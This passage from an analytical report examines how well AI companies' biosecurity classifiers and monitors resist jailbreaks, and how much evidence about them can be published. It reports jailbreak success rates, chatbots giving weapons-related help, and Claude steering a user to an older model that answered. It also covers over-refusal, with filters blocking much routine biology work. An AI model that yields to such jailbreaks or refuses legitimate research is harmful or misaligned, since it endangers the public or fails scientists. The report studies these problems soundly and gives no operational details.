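Anthropic then tried to reduce the refusals while keeping the protection. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, bounty hunters attacked four successive designs, trying to get eight target questions answered. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if more than five of the answers it produced scored at least half as well as an unprotected model's. AI models scored the answers.

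| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that worked on every question | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers, which read prompts and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads them together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap first check, then a more careful one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% |
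| The final version, which also uses the model's internal states | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. That is a good result for a system that refuses only 1 request in 2,000.

The final version's clean record in the bounty doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. Bounty hunters found none for the third design in 569,000 attempts, but Anthropic discloses in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version had about a third as many attempts.

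It is also unclear how much better the final version is. If it had the same rate of serious weaknesses per attempt as the third design, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 of them on average, with a 48 per cent chance of finding one or none. At the oldest design's rate, that chance would still be about 12 per cent. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments during the series, which makes the designs harder to compare.

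A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Anthropic tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model normally got 74.2 per cent right, but only 32.3 per cent under one jailbreak and 49 per cent under the other. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore receive poor advice. Developers can't rely on this, because the drop in accuracy differed so much between the two jailbreaks and was small with the UK institute's. Testers can measure the drop only if they can also question the unprotected model, which is a good reason to give some outsiders that access.

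### One message or a whole project

OpenAI reported that its biology monitor had a recall of 83.8 per cent on individual exchanges, so it missed about one dangerous exchange in six. Whether that is good enough depends on what an attacker needs.

If a user sends five dangerous messages, each with the same independent chance of detection, there is a 59 per cent chance that the monitor misses at least one. That is bad if a single answer could do serious harm. But the chance that it misses all five is about 1 in 9,000. If a reviewer reads every alert and acts quickly, the same monitor would catch nearly everyone who needs a long conversation.

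Real messages aren't independent, because a user who has found a disguise that gets past the monitor will probably keep using it, and the monitor may miss the whole project. An outsider judging a monitor would therefore need to know what share of complete harmful projects it catches, including disguised ones, as well as what share of single harmful messages.

Outside biology tests reported in a system card can show how well safeguards work only if the safeguards were on. OpenAI had switched off the biological filter for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, so those tests don't show how well the filter works.

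### How much a clean record proves

Outsiders can send dangerous test requests through ordinary-looking accounts to estimate what share of such requests the safeguards block (their recall). If the safeguards block all 300 requests in a test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 per cent on their true failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

A safeguard that passes all 300 tests could still fail 1 per cent of the time, and an attacker can try more than once. At that rate, the probability of at least one success in 200 independent tries is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, so a patient person would probably get through in a few days. To establish that 200 tries have less than a 5 per cent chance of success, testers would have to show a failure rate below about 0.026 per cent, which takes nearly 12,000 requests without a failure.

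The limit also applies only to the methods that the testers tried. If they divided their 300 requests equally among 30 methods, each method got 10 tests, and the failure rate for any one method could still be as high as 26 per cent. A new approach can defeat a system that survived hundreds of thousands of attempts by others, as happened when expert testers with automated tools broke Anthropic's third design.

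Banning accounts makes an attacker less likely to succeed. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each failed try has a 5 per cent chance of getting the account closed, the attacker has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. But someone who can open ten accounts one after another has about an 84 per cent chance. How easily a banned user can return may therefore matter as much as the classifier's recall. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days.

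### Tests that the companies did not control

*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), The Star's reprint of an April 2026 New York Times article, describes more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the Times. Many came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He had obtained answers he considered dangerous from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one exchange, ChatGPT declined to help with a calculation and then did a closely related one, so a company that counted refusals might have recorded the exchange as a block.

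David Relman's case was different because a developer had hired him to test a model before its release. He told the newspaper that the company added some safeguards after his findings, but he thought they were insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents him from naming the company, so outsiders can't repeat his test on the released model.

The newspaper also ran a small test. Esvelt had said that Anthropic adjusted Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to agriculture. When the reporters asked about that threat, Claude refused and suggested switching to an earlier version, which answered in detail. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said this was intentional, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. Someone who tested only the newer model would have recorded that the safeguard worked.

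In October 2025, NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* reported the same weakness at OpenAI. NBC News tested one simple jailbreak on questions about several kinds of weapon. The jailbreak failed all 20 times on GPT-5, the flagship model at the time. It worked 49 per cent of the time on GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT switched to when users reached their message limit, and 93 per cent of the time on the older o4-mini. Two models that anyone could download answered 243 of 250 harmful questions.

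GPT-5's 20 refusals are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. A free user reached the limit after 10 messages in five hours, so even if GPT-5 always refused, it would have protected that user's account only until then. The latest Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok models all refused under the same jailbreak, but this is limited evidence about their safeguards, because a jailbreak found on one company's models may not work on another's.

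*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026), written for the research network GNET, describes how the safety company Alice tested several flagship models in February 2026. Alice's researchers behaved like a lone attacker with little expertise and used only ordinary conversation, with no technical jailbreaks. In one 54-page session, a model gave detailed help with every stage of a biological plot. Experts with doctorates in chemistry and biology reviewed the answers, and Alice counted an answer as a failure only if they judged it both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on.

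That is a stricter standard than most journalists can apply. But Klempner, who works for Alice, gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell whether the 54-page session was typical or the worst of hundreds. Alice also has a commercial interest in showing that models need more testing. The example still shows that long conversations can defeat safeguards that seem adequate when tested one question at a time.

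Researchers at the technology company Cisco reported more failures in July. They got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, and their success rate reached 88 per cent, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026).

Claude withstood 1,736 hours of attack in Anthropic's test but failed in five turns in Cisco's, probably because the tests counted different things as success. Cisco's researchers sought information about biological weapons, while participants in Anthropic's bounty program had to get detailed answers to most of a fixed list of questions. A model can easily fail Cisco's test and pass Anthropic's, so a headline about either result should say how that test defined success.

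### When is plausible text usable help?

The companies denied that the conversations in The New York Times were detailed enough to let someone cause harm. Google said its own biology experts had found only public, harmless information in the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model. It added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. That is slightly at odds with calling the answers harmless, though a cautious company might block them anyway.

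A layperson can't settle this by reading the transcripts. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed 10 of the answers NBC News obtained from one of the downloadable models. She found that individual steps often looked correct but seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. A reporter would have seen only a confident-sounding list of instructions. An answer with mistakes can also be useful. A Google tool gave one scientist 8,000 words on how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The scientist told the newspaper that the answer wasn't entirely accurate but could still help someone considerably.

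Experts can also disagree about how much an answer would help, because that depends on who receives it. The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven specialists. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, who often have more trouble turning a virus into a weapon than making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could put a virus together from instructions, and compared the task to reassembling a Swiss watch. He worried more about experienced users.

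The claim that the information is already public also needs testing. Even if every fact in an answer is in some journal, the model may have saved the user the hard work of finding, selecting and ordering those facts. Trials can measure this help by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. The UK AI Security Institute has run such a comparison on writing laboratory protocols. A transcript alone can show that a safeguard failed, but not how much the failure helped the user, because it includes no comparison group.

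### Blocking too much

It is much easier for outsiders to test whether a safeguard wrongly blocks harmless requests than whether it lets dangerous ones through. Anyone can show wrongful blocking by asking harmless questions, and publishing those questions doesn't help attackers.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, fell back to a weaker model on about 8 per cent of the tasks in a general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI's much higher figure doesn't conflict with this, because it covered only biology and cybersecurity.

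Anthropic replied in August that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative, it said, was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless, as a safety margin. That is defensible for a new model, but the consequences can be serious. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

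A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for biology requests. If 1 per cent of a service's requests were about biology and nearly all its refusals were of those requests, an overall rate of 0.05 per cent would mean that the service refused about 5 per cent of biology requests. The rate for virologists would probably be higher. Before Fable 5 came out, Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology firm American Wetware complained in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience with the leading models was "one of frustration".

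*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models in 16 configurations on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard that a model could find only by analysing the data. Each configuration ran three times on every task. The configurations refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Most refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

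Most refusals came from the companies' filters rather than the models. For example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4 per cent. Configurations that refused more of the routine tasks also refused more of the hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to alarming words more than to the underlying biology.

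The inference is plausible, but the researchers built the test to expose this weakness. They put many alarming words in the routine tasks and kept them out of the hazardous ones. A real attacker might be less careful to avoid such words. The researchers also say that the routine tasks are not completely safe, so a refusal isn't always a mistake. Several of the researchers work for firms that want AI models to help with biological research.

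SecureBio reached a milder conclusion. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists write 542 questions. Models should always refuse to answer 249 of them for the general public, answer another 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports the results for 52 models. Refusal rates on the dangerous questions ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Nearly every model answered almost all the harmless questions, and the strictest answered 75 per cent.

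The two studies disagree partly because they define a harmless request differently. BioTIER's harmless questions cover basic biology or general facts about risky subjects. The other study's routine tasks are professional work, and some of them might well fall into SecureBio's middle group, which a public model ought to refuse. So the same company can look well calibrated or badly overcautious depending on which set of requests is used to test it.

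*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) controls for wording more directly. Its 141 questions come in 47 sets of three that share the same framing and differ only in how risky the biology is. A model that refuses all three is probably reacting to the subject, while one that refuses only the riskiest is distinguishing between levels of risk.

Repeating a test with the same questions can also reveal changes that a company hasn't announced. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of SecureBio's dangerous questions rose by almost 30 per cent, without it refusing more of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous questions than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Test results in a system card published on the day of release may therefore be out of date by the time anyone relies on them.

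Outsiders could check Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's biology fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent, but harmless questions can't show whether a looser filter still catches dangerous requests. Anthropic said that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research biology, but did not say in its announcement what share of such requests it would catch.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

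A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and railways. For safeguards against biological misuse, the argument has to connect several claims:

- Without safeguards, the model could help someone make a weapon.
- Getting past the safeguards takes a certain amount of skill and time.
- Few people who want a weapon would put in that effort.
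- The company would notice most of those who did, and would close the route they used.
- The help that the rest obtained would add little to their chance of success.

Companies often assume the first claim as a precaution and don't try to prove it, as OpenAI did in its 2025 *GPT-5* system card. If the assumption is wrong, the risk is lower than they assumed. The tests by the UK institute and the bounty hunters are evidence for the second claim.

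The weakest step is inferring from these test results how real attackers would behave. No one has good data on how many people would give up when a jailbreak takes 7 hours instead of 10 minutes. Klempner writes that roughly half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort doubles. If that held here, the UK institute's 40-fold increase in effort would leave about 2.5 per cent of them. If only a tenth dropped out at each doubling, 57 per cent would remain. The same test result could therefore mean that the safeguards deter nearly all would-be attackers or fewer than half.

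How much protection a safeguard gives also depends on the attacker. One that takes an expert seven hours to break could stop a lone amateur who has no expert to ask, but a state laboratory can assign someone to the problem and have it solved by the next day.

Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can copy it in minutes instead of finding their own. The UK institute's 10-minute result came from a weakness that was already public. The effort needed to find a jailbreak then matters less than how long it keeps working, which outsiders can test by reporting one and trying it again later. NBC News did something similar. OpenAI asked for reports of weaknesses in August 2025, and NBC then sent the company its findings. When NBC published its article in October, the jailbreak still seemed to work on several of the models. Two of the models NBC had tested were downloadable,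 and OpenAI cannot fix the copies that people already have.

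## How much can be published without helping an attacker?

NBC News sent OpenAI its jailbreak results, and OpenAI had time to act before the article came out. Even so, the article that gave the public a reason to doubt the safeguards also showed anyone who wanted weapons advice which of OpenAI's models were easiest to get past. Outside tests and threat reports all have this problem to some degree, because the details that let a reader check a claim about safeguards can also help an attacker defeat them.

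In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this problem its usual name. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared person needs. Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to sort through, and experts who announce which ones worry them most help narrow the choice.

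One group of researchers faced the first two hazards when they asked whether AI could invent nerve agents. Their program produced 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours, according to the radio station WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They published the result as a warning but withheld the chemical structures. This avoided the data hazard but not the idea hazard, because readers now know such a search is quick.

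Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards covers the harms that true information can cause. It doesn't weigh them against the benefits of information, and it leaves out the harm that false information does. A company deciding what to publish has to consider the benefits and the harm from false information as well. If it exaggerates how well its safeguards work, a government that believes the claim may fail to act on a real danger.

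### What a report on safeguards can give away

A full transcript of a conversation about a pathogen may contain the biological help that the safeguard should have blocked, so publishing it could give that help to every reader. Publication also can't be undone, since people can copy the text before anyone removes it.

A working jailbreak contains no biological information, and the developer can make it useless by changing the safeguard. Until that happens, publishing it lets a beginner skip work that took an expert at the UK AI Security Institute more than seven hours.

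Companies and testers can also reveal which requests a safeguard stops and which it lets through. Attackers can look for this boundary themselves, but each refused request carries a risk. If each refusal had a 5 per cent chance of getting the account closed, someone refused 20 times while searching would have about a 64 per cent chance of losing the account. A detailed description of the boundary would save attackers the search, while a rough one would help them less and still be useful to many other people, such as virologists who need to know what a model will refuse before they plan their work around it.

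Naming the services that answer questions others refuse could draw attackers to them, but this risk is probably small because anyone can put the same question to ten chatbots in an afternoon. The names are useful to customers and regulators, and a lax developer's managers may not act until they are publicly embarrassed. SecureBio's comparison of refusal rates would be of little use to a regulator who didn't know which model was which. The argument for naming is weaker for downloadable models, because developers can't fix the copies people already have.

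In all these cases, the harm depends on how much effort an attacker saves by reading the published detail instead of finding it alone, which is the same comparison that defines uplift.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic withheld the names of the research institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents and research techniques in its five cases. It did name chikungunya, avian influenza and the orthopoxviruses, so "specific" presumably refers to strains, genes and the identities of the toxins. Its two stated reasons are that it does not claim the scientists intended harm and that identifying them or their laboratories could endanger them. It does not separately explain why it left out the agents and techniques, but the risk of helping someone repeat the work is an obvious reason.

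These are good reasons. If an American company publicly linked a scientist to biological weapons, the scientist could lose their job or worse, and would have no hearing at which to respond.

The omissions still make Anthropic's account much harder to assess. Without the institutions' names, the public can't confirm that a military institute was to carry out the chikungunya research, or ask the institute for its side. Without the countries' names, readers can't look up the international compliance assessments that Anthropic cites in the venom case. Some governments publish such assessments, and a reader who knew the country could probably check Anthropic's summary against the relevant passage in a few minutes. The missing agents and techniques matter most to biologists, who need them to judge how dangerous the experiments were and whether Claude's help with the influenza research was as "clerical"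 as Anthropic says.

Anthropic's reasons for withholding information also don't explain every omission. Publishing the dates of its 30-day sweep and the number of projects with dual-use potential would not identify a scientist or teach anyone biology. Anthropic has a better reason for not explaining how it found four of the five cases, because that might help other users avoid detection.

Anthropic arguably published too much in one place, where it explains why one of the viruses might appeal to someone planning an attack. Specialists already know the reasoning, but readers don't need it to judge the safeguards, and this kind of remark is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

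Anthropic was fairly open about evasion, describing the relays, fake accounts and rerouting software in general terms, without instructions for building them. The people who run such relays already know the methods, so the description mostly helps other developers, who can look for the same pattern on their own services. A beginner may learn that relays exist, but that risk seems acceptable.

Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic gave different evidence to different audiences. It published the web domains of the fake dating apps and outlined how the apps had evaded app-store review, but it sent the identities of their app-store publishers to Apple and Google instead of publishing them. It similarly took the chikungunya findings to governments and the affected AI companies. The public does not know what those recipients concluded. If one of them had said publicly whether the full evidence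 supported Anthropic's account, readers would have had some basis for judging it without anyone having to name a scientist.

### Is a jailbreak like a software flaw?

People who favour openness can point to companies' long record of hiding or distorting evidence about their products. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, mention Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests, the tobacco industry's funding of friendly scientists, and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its drug Vioxx. Nobody has shown that an AI company has done anything like this with its biology safeguards, but readers can't rule it out if only the company sees the evidence. Publishing an attack method also lets other developers defend against it before someone tries it on them, and gives the company with the flaw a reason to fix it quickly.

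The argument for secrecy is that protecting people from a virus is harder than repairing a software flaw. Once a developer has repaired a software flaw, its published description loses most of its value to attackers. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute, if one is possible at all, and in the meantime attackers can still use published instructions for making the virus.

The usual compromise in computer security is for researchers to tell the maker about a flaw privately, wait for a fix, and then publish. This suits a jailbreak on a hosted model rather well. In one respect it is easier than with ordinary software, because the developer can change a classifier for every user at once without waiting for millions of people to install an update.

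A fix for a jailbreak is often less complete than a fix for a software flaw. A classifier trained to stop one jailbreak may miss a variation on it, so the published method can still give attackers a place to start. The same method may also work on other companies' models, so a private warning has to reach all of them. If a model is downloadable, no one can apply the fix to every copy. Testers can reasonably publish a method once developers have dealt with it, but any biological advice they extracted with it is as useful after the fix as before, so the delay does not make that advice safe to publish.

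How well secrecy works also depends on the number of attackers. So many people look for flaws in software that someone hostile will probably find any given flaw before long, which makes secrecy a poor defence. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large maker of custom DNA, told WBHM that biotechnology is different. He said Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and he thinks the number of people who really want to misuse such services may be very close to zero. The count of referrals leaves out any dangerous orders that Twist failed to notice, just as a count of blocked attempts leaves out those that got through.

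If Diggans is right, secrecy should last longer in biology because few people are searching for the flaw, and a headline might reach someone who would never have found it. But a headline would also reach very few people who want to exploit the flaw.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists publicly debated how much dangerous research to publish long before chatbots. By autumn 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them.

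The board first advised the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Before the experiments, scientists had not been sure that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and the board wanted health officials to know that it could. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard to avoid a data hazard. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the editors would consider this only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the full details had some way of getting them.

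By March 2012, the government had still not found a secure way to share the redacted parts of the papers. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* explains that export-control laws apply once somebody withholds information for security reasons, and that these laws would have made such sharing impossible. One board member later said the board would have preferred redaction but had concluded it wasn't feasible. The World Health Organization had meanwhile advised publishing both papers in full, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

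The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. It also worried that American redaction would damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic.

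The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to cause harm. They also doubted its benefit, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to detect such a virus before it spread. One dissenter, David Relman, later tested a chatbot for an unnamed AI company. Another, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that the meeting had been one-sided, because the board had heard how important the papers were for surveillance but not how well surveillance worked. The government accepted the majority's advice on 20 April (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*).

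Eighteen experts read the same papers and received the same classified briefing, but still disagreed about whether the text would help an attacker. In its later account of the dispute, NSABB acknowledged that such assessments depend on informed but subjective judgement. An AI company's view that a detail is too dangerous to publish therefore deserves consideration, but readers don't have to accept it as fact.

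The original plan to redact the papers failed largely because there was no secure and legal way to share the withheld material. A company that plans to withhold evidence should arrange a secure and legal way to show it to someone else before it has a case to publish. The board similarly said that scientists and their overseers should deal with dual-use problems in research early, rather than when a manuscript is ready for print.

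Redacting the method from the H5N1 papers removed much of their scientific value. AI companies have an easier task in this respect, because they can report how often a classifier works without including any virology.

### Sensitive data with a gatekeeper

In November 2012 NSABB suggested that it might be right to delay publishing some findings until countermeasures were widely available. A Microsoft project on screening DNA orders later followed much the same approach. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests so that customers can't buy the genes of a dangerous virus or toxin. The researchers found that AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite known toxins in ways that the screening software often missed. They produced more than 75,000 rewritten versions, working only on computers.

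*When AI Meets Biology*, by Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, compares the discovery to a "zero-day", a software flaw that has no fix yet. The team began work in late 2023, worked confidentially with partners for ten months on tests and fixes, and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. Bruce Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues then described the project in *Science* in October 2025. According to a journal summary on *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the research, updated software can flag dangerous proteins even after such redesign. WBHM reports that the update still misses a small fraction of them.

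Even with a fix in place, the officials and biosecurity specialists whom the team consulted disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. The team gave the sensitive data and code to a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which grants access as follows:

- Researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
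- A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
- Approved researchers sign a usage agreement, which includes a duty of confidentiality, and receive material from the tier that fits their purpose. The tiers run from low-risk summaries to working software.

The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the arrangement indefinitely.

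This arrangement is much better for a sceptical reader than a company's assurance that the evidence exists, because a qualified scientist can apply to see the data and someone other than Microsoft reviews the application. The H5N1 editors had asked for such an arrangement and did not get one.

People with access to the data still can't use it to answer questions that the original study didn't address. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall pointed out to WBHM that the team had not made any of the redesigned proteins, so nobody knew whether they would act like the originals. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues took up that question, using harmless proteins as stand-ins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. In July 2026, after the fix, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues returned to the weaknesses of screening in *The limits of sequence-based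 biosecurity screening tools*.

An AI company could deposit a collection of jailbreaks with a gatekeeper in much the same way. Real conversations would be harder to deposit because they contain private information about users who may be innocent. The *Science* team didn't have this problem because its data came from a computer experiment.

Others want to restrict access to biological tools and data as well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from the non-profit NTI to match access to each AI tool's risk. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's August 2026 report, told Axios that legitimate scientists should use a similar system to get the datasets most open to misuse. These restrictions would slow research, since much of biology relies on data that anyone can download.

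### Redaction that readers can check

McCaslin and colleagues offer companies a simpler way to handle sensitive details. Their standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of what a model knows about chemistry and biology. They refined it with comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Readers can give a company a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The criteria include the number of questions, the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong, and whether anyone involved disagreed with that conclusion.

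A company may black out the dangerous parts of a sample question if readers can still see how hard the task is. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a note replaces the laboratory steps and gives their number and approximate length. A company can also omit a sensitive detail without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body provides a statement about it for publication.

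Anthropic could have used both methods in September. Redacted excerpts from the influenza conversations might have shown whether Claude was tidying tables or choosing experiments, and a statement from an outside virologist could have covered what the excerpts left out. This would not have required a new kind of relationship, since several developers already share many details of their tests with bodies such as national AI safety institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three companies' reports with STREAM.

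STREAM measures how clearly a company describes a test, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test well. It also covers tests of a model's knowledge, not of its safeguards. Extending it to safeguards would require more criteria, for recall and false positives, though the rules on redaction could stay the same.

### Sharing among companies and with governments

Some information is most useful to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Under a March 2025 agreement, they exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities, and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have since shared collections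 of jailbreaks.

This is a sensible place to send a bypass method, because the recipients can fix their own models. But xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, and a user whom Claude refuses may well turn to one of them. The public also learns only that the companies shared something, not whether anyone fixed the problem.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides test results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those that a company should keep private. The tiers are deliberately cautious, allowing information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it should. This caution makes sense for a laboratory protocol but less so for an error rate, because the companies that apply the tiers also have commercial reasons to keep embarrassing figures private. A company that wants to withhold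 such figures should have to explain why.

Companies can also publish a redacted document and give governments the full version, which some laws now allow. A government can compare a company's evidence with intelligence that no company has. But the public then has to trust the government too, and it may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the work of a rival country's scientists. Legal doubts also remain, even when both sides want to share. Export-control law got in the way of sharing the H5N1 details in 2012, and Frontier Model Forum (2026) still calls for clearer frameworks and protections.

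### What to publish, and for whom

Publishing a monitor's overall error rates gives attackers almost no help. An attacker who learns its recall (the share of dangerous requests it catches) still doesn't know how to write a request that it will miss, and OpenAI has already published such a figure for its ChatGPT agent. Publishing a breakdown by topic is riskier. If a classifier caught 95 per cent of dangerous requests about viruses but only 40 per cent of those about toxins, attackers would know to concentrate on toxins. A developer could give the breakdown to vetted evaluators immediately and publish it after improving the weaker category.

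The table applies the same reasoning to the main kinds of evidence about safeguards.

| Item | Value to an evaluator | Value to an attacker | Fitting audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts** of blocks, bans and confirmed cases | Low alone, much higher together with recall and the number of users | Very low | The public |
| **Recall**, with intervals | High, because it shows what share of dangerous requests the safeguards catch | Low for an overall figure, higher for a breakdown by topic or method | The public for the overall figure, vetted evaluators and governments for the breakdown |
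| **False-positive rates** | High, both for interpreting counts and for measuring the cost to honest scientists | Very low | The public |
| **Category definitions** | High, because the other figures mean little unless readers know what counts as dangerous | Low for broad categories, high for exact rules and borderline examples | The public for broad categories, vetted evaluators for the exact rules |
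| **Transcripts** | High, because experts need them to judge how much the model helped | High if they contain usable biological advice, and publication is permanent | The public for redacted excerpts, vetted biologists for the full text |
| **Bypass methods** | High for repairing safeguards and repeating tests | Very high until developers fix the flaw, and lasting for downloadable models | Affected developers first, then vetted testers. The public can have a general description, the effort it took and whether the fix worked |

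## Who could check a company's own records, and what would they need to see?

A company can safely publish its overall error rates, but readers would still have to trust that it measured them honestly. The evidence that would settle most of the open questions is in private logs of conversations, classifier scores, reviewers' notes and account closure dates. With those logs, a biologist could judge whether Claude's help to the bird flu researcher really was clerical, and someone without scientific training could count how many of the "hundreds" of ChatGPT users had asked about a contagious disease.

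No company could publish its logs, because they contain private conversations and some dangerous biology. But it could let an outsider read them in confidence and publish the findings, as companies do when auditors examine their accounts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly argues that the company can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It says Anthropic will instead give outside evaluators deep access and have them share their evidence and conclusions.

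### How an audit would work

Before seeing any data, the auditor would write down what counts as a dangerous request, and would keep to that definition throughout. Otherwise the company could argue for a narrower one if the results looked bad. The auditor should also define "blocked" to mean that the user got no useful answer from any of the company's models, and should count separately the cases where a weaker model answered and those where the company banned the user after weeks of help. The auditor should also decide in advance whether to count messages, conversations or projects.

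The auditor then draws the sample, because a company that chose the conversations could leave out the embarrassing ones, perhaps without meaning to. The sample has to include conversations that no safeguard flagged, since any attempts the safeguards missed are among them. The auditor also has to check that the log is complete, for example by comparing it with the usage records the company keeps for billing. If those records show 100 million conversations and the log has 92 million, the company has to account for the other 8 million.

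Two vetted biologists independently label each sampled conversation. They don't know how the classifier scored it or whether the company blocked it. They also don't know which country the user was in, since a reviewer might judge the same question more harshly if it came from Iran than from Italy. Some conversations make sense only in context, so after recording a first judgement, the biologists can revise it after looking at the rest of the account and the user's institution.

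The auditor should publish how often the two biologists agree about the dangerous cases. Suppose each biologist marks 12 of 5,000 conversations as dangerous, and both mark 8 of the same conversations. They agree on 99.8 per cent of conversations, but on only half of the 16 that at least one of them marked.

The auditor also plants test accounts, because old conversations can't show how the safeguards would handle an attack nobody has tried yet. Experts write requests that meet the definition, and testers send them over several weeks. Only one senior person at the company knows about the test, and that person makes sure nobody calls the police. If the testers run 60 fictional projects and the company closes 45 of the accounts, it catches about 75 per cent of such projects, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 62 to 85 per cent.

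When the company closes a tester's account, the tester tries to return with a new email address or through a reseller. The auditor knows exactly how many testers came back, whereas the company can count only the returning users it recognises.

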